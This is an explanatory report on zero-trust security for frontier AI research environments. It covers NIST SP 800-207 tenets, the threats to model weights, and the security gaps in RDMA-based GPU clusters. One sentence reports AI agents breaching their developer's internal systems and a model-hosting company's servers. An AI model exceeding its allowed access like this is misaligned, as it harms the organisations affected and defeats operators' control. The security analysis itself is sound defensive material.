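# Zero-trust architecture in frontier AI research environments

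## What an AI research environment contains and why its network boundary is not enough

Zero trust is a computer security doctrine under which no person, device or program gets access to data or machines because of its place on a network or its position in an organisation. Every request must pass a policy check, and checks continue for as long as the access lasts. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out the doctrine's standard form in *Zero Trust Architecture*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with ordinary office networks and cloud services in mind.

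A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at least as capable as any in existence. Its researchers work on very large clusters of GPUs (the processors used for training), change their tools often, and hand a growing share of the work to AI agents, models that run commands and use tools. Its most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model. Security rules written for offices may not carry over to such a place, and may not let a developer rely any less on the honesty of the people who work there.

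### One experiment, from laptop to saved model

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new way of ordering the training data makes a model better at mathematics. The details differ between companies, but the experiment roughly follows these steps.

A researcher's work starts on a laptop. After login, the laptop holds tokens and keys, short pieces of data that prove to other systems that the login took place. A thief who copies these credentials may need nothing else from the machine. In *Security*, a talk on guarding AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops too, though this would probably become less common.

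The researcher uses the laptop to open a notebook, a web document (usually in the program Jupyter) whose code runs on a remote machine and whose results appear on the page. The researcher tries the new ordering on a small model there. By the end of the day, the notebook contains working code for the idea, charts showing whether it helped, and quite possibly a credential for the data it reads. The idea is worth stealing, and an unreleased method can be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, which makes it harder to guard than the weights.

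If the trial looks good, the researcher adds the code to a repository, the shared store where a team keeps its programs and their past versions. Anyone who copies the repository gets the methods of many colleagues at once. Once the code is there, automated pipelines test and build it, and they need their own credentials to do so. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which covers the company's research supercomputers as of that June, reports that the company limits who may create or start infrastructure pipelines because the service that runs them has access to secrets.

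The full-size run begins when the researcher submits a job to a scheduler, specifying the code, the number of GPUs and the number of hours. The scheduler finds free machines and starts the program on them. In 2024 OpenAI used Kubernetes, a common open-source system for running programs across many machines. The job runs unattended, so the program carries a credential in its own name. An intruder who controls the scheduler can start code on any machine it manages, which gives far more access than one job's credential.

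On the cluster, each GPU works on part of the problem and exchanges results with the others over a high-speed network called the cluster fabric. During training, the weights are held in the machines' memory. The program reads training data from shared storage and periodically writes the current weights there as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase all progress. One of these checkpoints becomes the saved model. Colleagues will want to test it, train it further or compare it with last month's model. Many people and programs therefore need to read the same storage.

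The saved model is the main target because it contains the result of all the earlier work. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a portion of a word), and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because many staff have to know it, and limits on network traffic can't stop an engineer from memorising it. Weights run to terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing or blocking the copy.

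### Three threats

Each step on this route involves two separate checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, for instance with a password and a code from a phone. Authorization determines whether that person or program may do what it requests, such as read a particular folder of checkpoints. Least privilege is the rule that authorization should give each person or program only the access its current task needs. The training job above would get permission to read one dataset and write to one folder. An intruder who took over the job could then use its credential to reach only those two places. Without such limits, the intruder could move from the first machine to others on the same network, which security engineers call lateral movement.

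An outsider with stolen credentials defeats authentication because the login is valid. In *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2010) argued that this weakness is inherent in networks, which carry only packets of data. A packet can contain a claim about who sent it, but no proof that the claim is true and no sign of what the sender intends.

Identity and permission checks don't stop an employee who misuses valid access, because the person is who they claim to be and is allowed to open the file. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Kindervag built his case around Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the American credit bureaus and so had access to their clients' passwords and codes. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left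 the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities. Ford Motor Credit, a customer, noticed the theft from its bills and from complaints. The case began with an insider and continued with outsiders using valid codes, so a single breach can involve both threats. Closing Cummings' own account would presumably not have ended the theft, since the codes belonged to the clients.

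Malicious software on an honest employee's machine can act with that employee's access, even when the login is genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 involving TanStack, a widely used set of free code libraries. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attackers' code took over the machine that built TanStack's releases and published malicious packages through the project's own legitimate process, without a stolen password. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used the credentials or reached customer data or intellectual property. It had begun rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, but those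 two machines did not have them yet. The attack's reach depended on what the two employees could access, which is why least privilege can limit the damage from such attacks.

A program can also go beyond what its user wants without any attacker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents breached OpenAI's internal systems while also breaking into servers of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company.

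### The perimeter and its critics

The older way to protect a company's computers is to control the traffic that crosses the boundary of its network. A firewall at the boundary lets through only the traffic its rules allow. Staff elsewhere connect by VPN, an encrypted link that puts their laptop on the internal network. Machines inside the boundary accept one another's connections with few or no checks. An AI developer might have its repository, notebooks, cluster and storage all inside the same boundary.

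None of the three threats has to break through the network boundary. An outsider with a researcher's credentials connects by VPN, just as the researcher would. The dishonest employee already works inside, and the poisoned library arrived as an ordinary download on an approved laptop. Rose and colleagues argued that perimeters fall short because nothing hinders attackers' lateral movement once they are through. An attacker on a laptop can reach the storage that holds the checkpoints in two steps, by way of a notebook server.

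Engineers knew about the problem early. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history of the subject, traces the well-known image of a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre to Bill Cheswick, who used it in 1990 to warn about the result of a gateway he had built between AT&T's private network and the early internet. Companies bought firewalls anyway because, as an Internet Architecture Board workshop recognised in 1994, securing a great many machines one by one was more work than most could manage. That reason applies with some force to a cluster of thousands of machines. But the single boundary became unmanageable as well. Paul Simmonds, a security chief at the drug company AstraZeneca, recalled 137,000 active addresses behind a firewall with some 2,500 undocumented rules whose purpose he did not know. He still thought firewalls were useful as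 a sieve that kept out amateur hackers and floods of junk traffic.

Two groups worked on alternatives at around the same time in the 2000s. The US Defense Department planned a "black core" for its worldwide network, in which data would stay encrypted from sender to receiver. Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009) contrasts this with a "striped core", where equipment along the way would repeatedly decrypt and re-encrypt the data. The DoD's *GIG Architectural Vision* (2007) attached protection to each exchange of information, and one of its aims was to defend against an adversary already inside the network. In Britain, according to Howells's *World without frontiers*, security chiefs from companies such as BP and Royal Mail began meeting in the summer of 2003 and founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004. They called the change "de-perimeterisation".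 The first of the forum's published principles was that protection should fit the particular asset at risk (Jericho Forum, 2007), which in practice meant shrinking the boundary until it enclosed a single asset. The forum declared its work done in 2013 (Dobson and Hietala, 2013).

The name that stuck came from Forrester, which dates the idea to 2009 in *A Look Back At Zero Trust*. Kindervag's September 2010 report told companies to stop distinguishing between a trusted internal network and an untrusted external one, secure every resource, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic. Spencer and Pizio find little new in it, and Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote. Spencer and Pizio also note that he presented the chewy centre as something security people had wanted, when Cheswick had coined the phrase as a criticism. Their more serious complaint is about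 the word "trust". Kindervag's slogan that security staff must stop trusting packets as if they were people is about networks, but his leading example was an employee, and he also wanted companies to verify what their users did. Spencer and Pizio argue that a doctrine of general mistrust sets the security team against the rest of the staff.

### What researchers need

Kindervag's examples came from credit files and payrolls, where a clerk who opens thousands of records is doing something unusual. In AI research, such broad access can be routine. A researcher investigating why a run went wrong may open dozens of checkpoints, other teams' code and several datasets without knowing beforehand which ones they will need. This makes least privilege harder to apply, because it works best when someone can specify the necessary access in advance.

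OpenAI wrote in 2024 that protecting unreleased weights was paramount, but that researchers needed enough access to be productive and exceptions to the controls were sometimes vital. Thiergart expected that the strict compartments of secret government programmes, where people see only their own piece of the work, would reduce productivity too much at AI companies.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky jobs, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing privileges, meaning access that a person or program keeps even when the current task doesn't need it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these changes came at "great cost and delays" to frontier research. When the company published it in mid-August, a significant number of jobs for its next model, Astra, were still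 on hold until engineers could move them to an environment that met the new rules.

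## What NIST SP 800-207 says zero trust is

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI isolated risky jobs and cut standing privileges. Both measures draw on ideas that NIST counts as elements of zero trust, and NIST expects most organisations to have some of these elements already. Its Special Publication (SP) 800-207, by Rose and colleagues, describes a complete zero-trust architecture. Private companies can choose whether to follow it.

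### Two definitions

Zero trust is a set of ideas about access decisions. Each decision should be accurate, cover a single request and grant least privilege, and the system's designers should assume that the network is already compromised. A zero trust architecture is one organisation's plan for applying those ideas, covering the components, how they connect, how work passes through them, and who may have access to what. NIST calls the machines and operating rules that result from the plan a zero trust enterprise. A company can therefore buy parts for a zero trust architecture but has to draw up the plan itself, and two AI developers could both adopt zero trust and build quite different systems.

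The stated goal of zero trust in NIST SP 800-207 is to "minimize uncertainty" in access decisions. In the September 2019 first draft, Rose and colleagues wrote "eliminate" instead, but conceded on the same page that uncertainty could not be eliminated.

Suppose the researcher who tested a new ordering of the training data wants to compare the result with last month's saved model, and uses an evaluation program on a company laptop to request access to it. NIST calls the saved model a resource, a term that covers data, services, machines and computing time. The subject is whoever or whatever asks for access, here the combination of the researcher, the evaluation program and the laptop. The company can't be certain about any of the three, because a thief may have the researcher's credentials and the program or the laptop may carry malware.

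### The seven tenets

NIST SP 800-207 lists seven tenets that a zero-trust design should include, whereas many earlier descriptions focused on what to remove, chiefly the firewall around the whole network. The document's examples come from personnel and accounting offices, but each tenet has a fairly direct counterpart at an AI developer.

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource. At an AI developer the saved models and training data qualify, and so do the scheduler, the notebook server and the GPUs' computing time. A company that guarded its saved models but left the scheduler open would have a gap here, since an intruder could submit a job that reads the models. The company may also count employees' own devices if these can reach its resources.

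2. All communication needs protection, wherever the machines are. A request from inside the data centre must meet the same requirements as one from a hotel's Wi-Fi. When the evaluation program fetches last month's model, the connection should keep the contents secret, reveal any tampering and prove where the data came from, even if the storage stands in the next room.

3. Access comes one session and one resource at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs. A session is the period of use that one grant of access covers. Approval to read last month's model doesn't carry over to this month's, and it doesn't let the researcher overwrite or delete anything.

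4. Policy is dynamic. Each decision depends on the current state of the account, the program and the device, and may also depend on past behaviour or on circumstances such as the time of day. The researcher's request might succeed on a Tuesday afternoon from a laptop with current software, and fail at three in the morning from a laptop with an unknown program on it. The rules can vary with the sensitivity of the resource, so an unreleased frontier model would have tighter ones than a small test model. Least privilege applies to visibility too: a colleague with no access to the model might not even see its name in a listing.

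5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and programs, and takes none of them on trust. Under this tenet a company could refuse access to its code from any machine without the required security settings, such as the two that the TanStack malware reached at OpenAI. In the second draft, of February 2020, Rose and colleagues still wanted organisations to ensure that devices were "in the most secure state possible". The final text has them monitor and measure that state, which is a good deal easier.

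6. Authentication and authorization happen before access and may happen again during it. Policy sets the occasions, for instance that a certain time has passed, that the subject wants to change a resource, or that its activity looks unusual. An hour after opening the older model, the researcher might have to tap a security key again before deleting an old checkpoint. NIST wants organisations to balance the security gained this way against usability and cost.

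7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, its network and the requests it receives, and uses this to improve its policies. If the logs show that the evaluation team has never written to the folder of saved models, the company can withdraw the team's permission to write there. The logs and access rules need strong protection themselves, because an intruder could learn from them which accounts can read the weights.

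NIST calls these tenets "the ideal goal" and accepts that an organisation may not fully implement all of them. The 2019 draft had no such caveat and only six tenets, without the one on collecting information. Since NIST sets no minimum, a developer that meets five tenets well and two badly can still say it follows SP 800-207, and outsiders learn little from the claim unless they know which two it meets badly.

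The tenets apply to an organisation's own work and its work with partners, but not to anonymous members of the public. A developer's free chatbot is therefore mostly outside their scope, but they do cover the servers that hold the chatbot's weights, because staff and internal programs have access to those servers.

### How the components handle a request

In NIST's model, a policy enforcement point is a gateway that opens, monitors and closes the connection between a subject and a resource. A policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or withdraw access, and a policy administrator carries out the decision by sending commands to the enforcement point. NIST calls the engine and the administrator together the policy decision point, and some products combine them in a single service.

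When the researcher asks for last month's model, software on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine gets the researcher's account and permissions from the company's identity system. A monitoring system reports whether the laptop is up to date and whether it has any known weaknesses. The engine may also use warnings about new malware, records of recent network activity, and rules specific to the saved model. NIST lets each organisation decide how much weight to give each source.

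Suppose the engine approves read access only. It logs the decision, and the administrator creates a credential for this session and configures the enforcement point to accept the connection. The evaluation program can start reading the file only after these steps.

NIST wants two kinds of traffic kept separate. The control plane carries messages about access, and the data plane carries the organisation's work, such as the contents of the saved model. The two planes may share cables as long as ordinary laptops and storage machines can't directly reach the control plane. Enforcement points connect to both planes. Without the separation, an intruder on the researcher's laptop could try to send an enforcement point false commands in the administrator's name.

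The separation also means that terabytes of weights never pass through the policy engine. They do pass through an enforcement point, because NIST requires all of an organisation's working traffic to go through at least one. A gateway built for personnel files may be far too slow for model weights. NIST tells organisations to provide enough capacity, and warns that work suffers when an enforcement point can't reach the policy administrator. At an AI developer, such a failure could prevent a training run from saving its next checkpoint. NIST suggests running policy enforcement in several locations to reduce this risk.

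The decision components are themselves a target. A human administrator who can edit the engine's rules can approve access that the company never intended, so NIST asks for logs and audits of every rule change.

Real organisations also have more than one decision point. In Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, Brian Soby, technology chief of the security company AppOmni, pointed out that online applications enforce their own settings for who may see what. Zero-trust plans often leave such applications out, and Soby said attackers had exploited this gap in numerous breaches. AppOmni sells protection for these applications, but the problem could also arise at an AI developer. If a researcher uploads charts and sample outputs to an outside experiment-tracking service, a colleague can share them from that service with no request to the company's own policy engine.

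Suppose that forty minutes into the session, the monitoring system finds malware on the researcher's laptop. The policy engine receives the report and withdraws its approval. The policy administrator then signals the enforcement point, which closes the connection. After a less serious warning, the policy administrator could pause the session until the researcher logged in again.

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide, includes cases like this among its demonstrations. Hamlin (2025), writing for the identity-security company SGNL, picks out several: a device fails a compliance check during an active session, a user fails to log in again, or an account attempts something it has no permission to do.

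Withdrawing access doesn't protect data already on the laptop. If the evaluation program had copied half the model before the connection closed, that half is now on a machine with malware.

### The implicit trust zone

An enforcement point can only check what passes through it. NIST calls the area behind it the implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted to at least the level that the last checkpoint required. NIST compares this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have gone through security once mix with staff and aircraft crew, and everyone is considered trusted.

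If the company puts one gateway in front of its whole storage system, the zone contains every saved model. Once the researcher's program passes the gateway to read last month's model, it can open all the others too, unless the storage system runs its own checks. Putting a gateway in front of each model shrinks the zone to a single model. NIST wants the zones as small as possible, so it wants enforcement points close to the resources. Some zone always remains, so no working system reaches the goal of "zero" trust.

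### Four ways to place the checks

NIST SP 800-207 describes four deployment models, which an organisation may combine. They differ mainly in where the enforcement point is located, and each leaves something unchecked.

| Model | Where the check happens | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and gateway | In software on the company laptop (the agent) and at a gateway directly in front of each resource | Possibly, other programs on an approved laptop |
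| Enclave | At a gateway around a group of resources, such as a data centre | Movement between resources inside the group |
| Portal | At a single gateway that needs no special software on the device | The device's condition between connections, and much of it during them |
| Sandbox | At a gateway that accepts requests only from approved programs, which run in isolated compartments on the device | The rest of the device, and flaws inside an approved program |

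The agent-and-gateway arrangement gives a saved model the smallest implicit trust zone. NIST lists no particular drawback for it, but says the company must manage its devices well and each resource must be able to communicate with a gateway. The gap in the table is inferred from the sandbox model, which NIST presents as a way to protect a program from other software on the same machine.

NIST recommends the enclave model, in which one gateway protects a group of resources, for old applications and for data centres where individual gateways are impractical. An AI developer might have to protect a whole storage cluster this way. A researcher would pass one check at the edge and might then see the names of models they have no permission to open. An intruder who got inside could move between the machines without meeting another enforcement point.

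A portal suits a visiting collaborator who brings a personal laptop. The collaborator logs in through a web page. The company learns something about the laptop then, but may be unable to monitor it for malware afterwards. Attackers can also find the portal and flood it with traffic.

In the sandbox model, the evaluation program would run in its own compartment, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). The enforcement point would refuse requests for the AI model from anything else on the laptop, including malware that arrived by email. It would not stop malware in a code library used by the evaluation program, because that malware would already be inside the compartment. NIST therefore warns that the organisation must keep every sandboxed program secure, which may take more effort than monitoring the devices.

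### Per request or per session

NIST SP 800-207 defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", but it does not generally require the policy engine to approve every file a researcher opens or every command they type. Under Tenet 3, access is granted per session, and trust may have been evaluated "sometime recently" rather than directly before the session or transaction begins.

The drafts suggest that this was deliberate. In the 2019 version, the definition did not include "per-request", and tenet 3 described access as "per-connection". Rose and colleagues introduced both "per-request" and "per-session" in the February 2020 draft, so they presumably saw no conflict between the two terms. In that draft, the remark about timing came right after the sentence on evaluating trust in the requester. The final edition has a sentence on least privilege between the two, which makes the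 remark harder to follow. The final wording is also slightly stricter than the drafts' "sometime previously", which could mean last year.

The two phrases are consistent if "request" means a request for access to a resource. Each request gets its own decision, and an earlier login is not enough for approval. Approval opens a session in which the evaluation program may read the saved model many times, but it needs a new request to read a different model.

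The choice of interpretation affects both speed and safety. Developers often split a large saved model into many files. If every file read needed a fresh decision, the evaluation program would keep stopping to wait for the policy engine, and any fault in the engine would halt it. But a change in the company's information would take effect at the next read.

If per-session access is interpreted loosely, the company checks the researcher once in the morning and lets the session run. If the monitoring system finds malware on the laptop forty minutes into an eight-hour session, the laptop still keeps its access for another seven hours and twenty minutes. Tenet 6 would prevent most of this continued access, because it calls for monitoring throughout the session and a new check when policy requires one. Ending the session as soon as malware is reported is nearly as safe as making an access decision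 at every read, and it requires far fewer decisions. Neither approach protects the data during the first forty minutes, when the policy engine had no reason to refuse access.

Hamlin argues for evaluating access continuously rather than periodically, and for granting temporary access for a specific purpose instead of using temporarily privileged accounts. This goes further than the wording of tenet 3 requires. SGNL sells identity-security products, so Hamlin has a commercial interest in the stricter reading, though tenet 6 supports the argument.

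Much also depends on what the company counts as one resource. If it treats all its storage as one resource and a working day as one session, a single approval covers every saved model for the rest of the day. This would meet the "per-session" wording of tenet 3 but not the rest of the tenet, which is that access should carry only the privileges the task needs.

### What SP 800-207A adds for cloud programs

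Many cloud programs consist of small services that call one another over a network. If the researcher's evaluation program works like this, one click may cause it to call a catalogue of models, which then calls storage. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), which NIST issued as SP 800-207A, explains how to check those calls as well.

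Each service gets a workload identity, a credential that belongs to the running program and not to a person. A small program called a sidecar proxy runs beside each service, intercepts all its traffic in and out, and acts as the enforcement point. Other proxies control traffic entering and leaving the cluster. Because the checks happen outside the service's code, a researcher who writes a new service doesn't have to build them in and can't leave them out by mistake.

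Rules can then refer to services by identity. For example, the company might let the evaluation service read from the model catalogue but not change it. Traditional firewall rules refer to network addresses, which change whenever the system moves a program to another machine. Chandramouli and Butcher still keep some firewall rules, partly because regulations require them and partly because a request's location is still some evidence of its risk. They expect the combination to be safer than either kind of rule alone.

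They also say that services would ideally authenticate to each other for every request, but that this would slow responses too much. Services therefore authenticate when they connect, and the connection lasts no longer than the service's identity certificate is valid, or as little as 15 to 30 minutes. The user's permissions are still checked on every request, and each service along the way also verifies a token that represents the user.

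Even the shortest of these limits leaves enough time to copy a terabyte of weights, which takes a little over 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A service that checks every request may also rely on outdated permissions. Chandramouli and Butcher allow a service to check the user's permissions against the token itself, without contacting the policy decision point. If the company withdraws the researcher's access after issuing the token, such a check may keep succeeding until the token expires.

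NIST SP 800-207 assumes that a user's action lies behind every request. This assumption fits a researcher who clicks a button to load a model, but it applies less well to a training job that runs unattended for weeks.

### Federal guidance since 2020

NIST has not revised SP 800-207 since publishing it in August 2020 (Rose et al.), and its catalogue still listed only that edition in early December 2026. Newer federal guidance covers how to build a zero trust architecture but does not change the definitions.

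Borchert and colleagues' 2025 guide describes 19 example architectures that they built in laboratories from commercial products, working with 24 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cisco. They publish each architecture's configuration and the results of their demonstrations, which cover ordinary logins, calls between services and the protection of individual data. The guide is voluntary. An AI developer could copy much of it for its office systems and perhaps its cloud services.

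In January 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, issued more detailed instructions to support the zero trust strategy of the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the strategy's 152 activities into five phases, which organisations can adapt to their circumstances. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*, the first phase is an inventory to find out which data, applications and services are critical and who currently has access to what. An AI developer would need the same information before it could write a sensible access rule for, say, a model saved last month.

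NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) puts the scope of the current guidelines at 42 capabilities and 91 activities, all at what the department calls target level. The other 61 activities are at a more advanced level, and MeriTalk reported that NSA said only that it might write guidelines for that level later. NSA released the guidelines for Phases One and Two on 30 January.

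## Trust based on network location, and the inside of a GPU cluster

Under tenet 2 of SP 800-207, a machine should not be trusted just because it is on the company's own network. Rose and colleagues tell designers that machines should always act as if an attacker is present on the network, and should therefore authenticate all connections and encrypt all traffic. Offices can mostly manage this because ordinary web and email programs already encrypt what they send. It is harder for a training job, whose machines constantly exchange data over a network built for speed, usually with no encryption and very few checks.

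### What the GPUs exchange

In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own portion of the training data. Training repeats a short cycle called a step. Each GPU runs its portion through the model and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. The GPUs then average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy of the weights, so all the copies stay identical.

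A frontier model doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so developers also split the model across GPUs. Each GPU then needs results from others mid-calculation, and a single step can involve a great many exchanges. According to *OnePiece* (2026), a paper on a large system for running AI models, GPUs share both gradients and model parameters (the weights). The cluster fabric therefore carries the weights that a thief would want.

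The GPUs also have to keep pace with one another. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes NCCLX, a library of programs that Meta uses for these exchanges, and reports that the largest training runs use 100,000 or more GPUs operating synchronously. No GPU can finish its step until the shared average arrives, so a delay on one machine can hold up all the others.

### How direct memory access avoids the usual checks

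When an ordinary program sends data to another machine, it hands the data to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel applies any firewall rules, copies the data into its own memory and passes it to the network card. The kernel on the other machine does much the same in reverse. Security software usually runs in the kernel or depends on it. The sidecar proxies in SP 800-207A depend on it because they can only check traffic that the operating system sends to them.

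All this copying takes time, so GPU clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the network card in one machine read or write the memory of another without either machine's kernel handling the data. NVIDIA's NCCL, the most common library for exchanges between GPUs, typically uses RDMA for traffic between machines, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025). *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) reports that RDMA achieves delays of microseconds (millionths of a second) and speeds above 100 gigabits per second.

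To set up an RDMA connection, a program first registers a region of its memory with the network card and receives a key for that region, called an rkey. It sends the rkey and the region's address to the programs it will work with. The two sides then create a queue pair, which is RDMA's version of a connection. After that, either program can instruct its card to move data, and the cards carry out the transfer.

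Anyone who holds a valid rkey and the matching address can read or write the memory with no further authentication, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025). The paper calls this suitable for trusted clusters but risky in public clouds. If a key leaks, or a program registers too large a memory region, one customer could copy another's data at high speed without anyone noticing.

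The built-in safeguards also do not stop a determined attacker. RoCE v2, the form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, has no direct support for encryption, and *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites earlier work showing how simple it is to hijack an existing connection despite the rkeys and packet numbering. In NIST's guide to large computing clusters, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223), Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn that when machines access each other's memory directly, they may lose protections that the kernel provides, such as SELinux, which restricts what each program may do.

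Optimizing for speed can also expose more memory. NCCLX sends data directly from where the training program stores it, without the usual copy into a separate buffer, so the program presumably has to register the memory that holds the weights or gradients themselves.

### What a check would cost

If a training step takes 5 seconds and includes 1,000 exchanges, one after another, an enforcement point that delays each exchange by 1 millisecond while it consults the policy engine would add 1 second, making the step 20% longer. These are round numbers for illustration, but a millisecond would be quick for a policy engine and is still far longer than the microseconds that RDMA needs. For a training run that cost $78 million, the figure reported for GPT-4, another 20% of computing time could add almost $16 million. The real slowdown might be smaller, because NCCLX and similar libraries carry out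 some exchanges while the GPUs are calculating, so part of the delay would not lengthen the step.

Occasional slow answers could slow the cluster more than the average delay does. Suppose the policy engine nearly always answers at once, but one check in a million takes a full second. With 100,000 GPUs and 1,000 exchanges each, a step requires 100 million checks, about 100 of which are slow. If every exchange involves all the GPUs, the slow checks add about a minute and a half to the 5-second step.

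One check when the job starts costs almost nothing. Even if it took a whole minute, it would lengthen a week-long run by 0.01%.

Checking every exchange would also add little safety. As with the files a researcher reads, it makes more sense to approve the job once and stop it if the monitoring system finds a problem.

Encryption adds a separate overhead, because it needs no decision from the policy engine. The machines can agree on keys when they connect, and then hardware has to encrypt and decrypt the data as fast as the fabric carries it. Researchers have built such systems, including sRDMA, which according to *MTRDMA* (2026) adds authentication and encryption in the network card. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* covers adding AES, a standard cipher, to RDMA. But a developer who buys a fast fabric and switches it on doesn't get these additions.

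### Where the checks can go

The scheduler is the obvious place for an enforcement point because every job has to pass through it. SP 800-223 places schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes in a protected part of the cluster and lets only machines inside the cluster's perimeter contact them. The scheduler can check who submitted the job, which code it will run and which data it needs before it assigns any GPUs.

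Kubernetes by default lets every program it runs open ordinary network connections to every other program in the cluster. An administrator can add rules to block these connections, but rules enforced by the kernel don't affect RDMA traffic. Guo and colleagues note that often only file permissions and the individual machines' operating systems separate one user from another. Depending on the configuration, an intruder who gains root (full administrator rights) on one GPU machine may in effect have root on all of them.

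A second opportunity to apply a control comes when two programs set up an RDMA connection. *MTRDMA* describes software that intercepts requests to create queue pairs or register memory, and refuses those that exceed a customer's quota. It never touches the data that flows afterwards. In an attack that exhausted a network card's internal cache, the victim's performance fell by 94.5% without the software and by 0.08% with it. The system worked with up to 256 customers. The quotas stop one customer from using up another's resources, but they don't keep data secret. The experiment shows that a control can act at set-up without slowing the exchanges that follow, and an identity check might go in the same place.

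Enforcement can also happen in the network hardware. Slingshot, a fabric for supercomputers, assigns traffic to numbered virtual networks that its switches keep separate. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) extends this to Kubernetes jobs, so a program can use RDMA only within its own virtual network. The data remains unencrypted. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests moving the RDMA software onto a network card with its own processor. The card could issue short-lived rkeys for small regions of memory and enforce the company's policy even if an intruder controls the main machine.

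These arrangements determine the size of the implicit trust zone. If the fabric isolates each job, the zone is a single job, which can still be very large. With eight GPUs to a machine, a job on 100,000 GPUs covers 12,500 machines that accept one another's data with no further check of identity. An intruder on any one of them already has part of the model, and may hold rkeys that give access to more of it. If the fabric doesn't isolate jobs, the zone includes every job on it. An intruder could then reach the frontier model's training run through a small test that a researcher started with an unreviewed code library.

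Storage may extend the zone further. SP 800-223 explains that most file systems on such clusters leave access control to the operating system of the machine that uses them. An attacker who controls a machine and attaches it to the file system has complete control over all the data there. The checkpoints from the researcher's experiment are therefore only as safe as the least secure machine that can attach to the file system.

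### NIST's four zones

SP 800-223 deals with high-performance computing, the general term for clusters that work on one large problem together. It was written for scientific supercomputers as much as for AI, but the layout is close to that of a training cluster. A companion document, SP 800-234, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to these systems, which NIST calls an overlay. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) published the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, for comment in May 2025, and the final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) followed a year later. Both versions adapt 60 controls and start from the moderate baseline, the middle of NIST's three levels. A developer might reasonably want the highest level for the weights of an unreleased frontier model.

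The table combines the zones of SP 800-223 with the login rules in the draft overlay.

| Zone | What it contains | Who can log in |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login machines, web portals and machines for moving data in and out | All authorised users and administrators |
| Management | The scheduler, configuration systems and logs | Administrators only |
| Computing | The GPU machines and the cluster fabric | Administrators, and users on machines the scheduler has assigned to them |
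| Storage | Training data, checkpoints and saved models | Administrators only, though users' programs can read and write files |

Outside networks connect only to the access zone. SP 800-223 also recommends several physical networks: one for administrators to manage the machines, the fabric for exchanges between GPUs, and possibly another for users to log in. An intruder with a researcher's credentials would arrive in the access zone and could submit jobs, but would have no direct route to the scheduler's settings. The draft overlay adds that administrators should reach the management zone by a path that doesn't overlap with the users' path.

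The zones don't fully separate jobs from one another, because different people use the same machines in turn. A finished job can leave data in GPU memory, including parts of a model. SP 800-223 strongly recommends cleaning the machines between jobs, for instance by resetting the GPUs or rebooting. The draft overlay asks operators to make sure that a GPU's memory is clear before the next user gets it. Otherwise, a job could read data left by an earlier job, even if the two could never have communicated while both were running.

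### Zero trust or a smaller perimeter

Dividing a network into zones is compatible with zero trust. Rose and colleagues list micro-segmentation as one of three main ways to build a zero trust architecture. It puts a single resource or a small group of related resources on its own section of the network, behind a gateway. But they expect that gateway to decide on individual requests and adapt when a threat appears. They call simple firewalls with fixed rules "a very poor choice" for the purpose, because such firewalls are costly to administer and slow to change.

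The borders between NIST's four zones at least partly meet this description. According to the draft overlay, access to one zone may not automatically carry over to another, and an organisation can require users to log in again with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, before moving between zones. The scheduler's decision about which machines a user can reach is also an access decision about a particular person and job.

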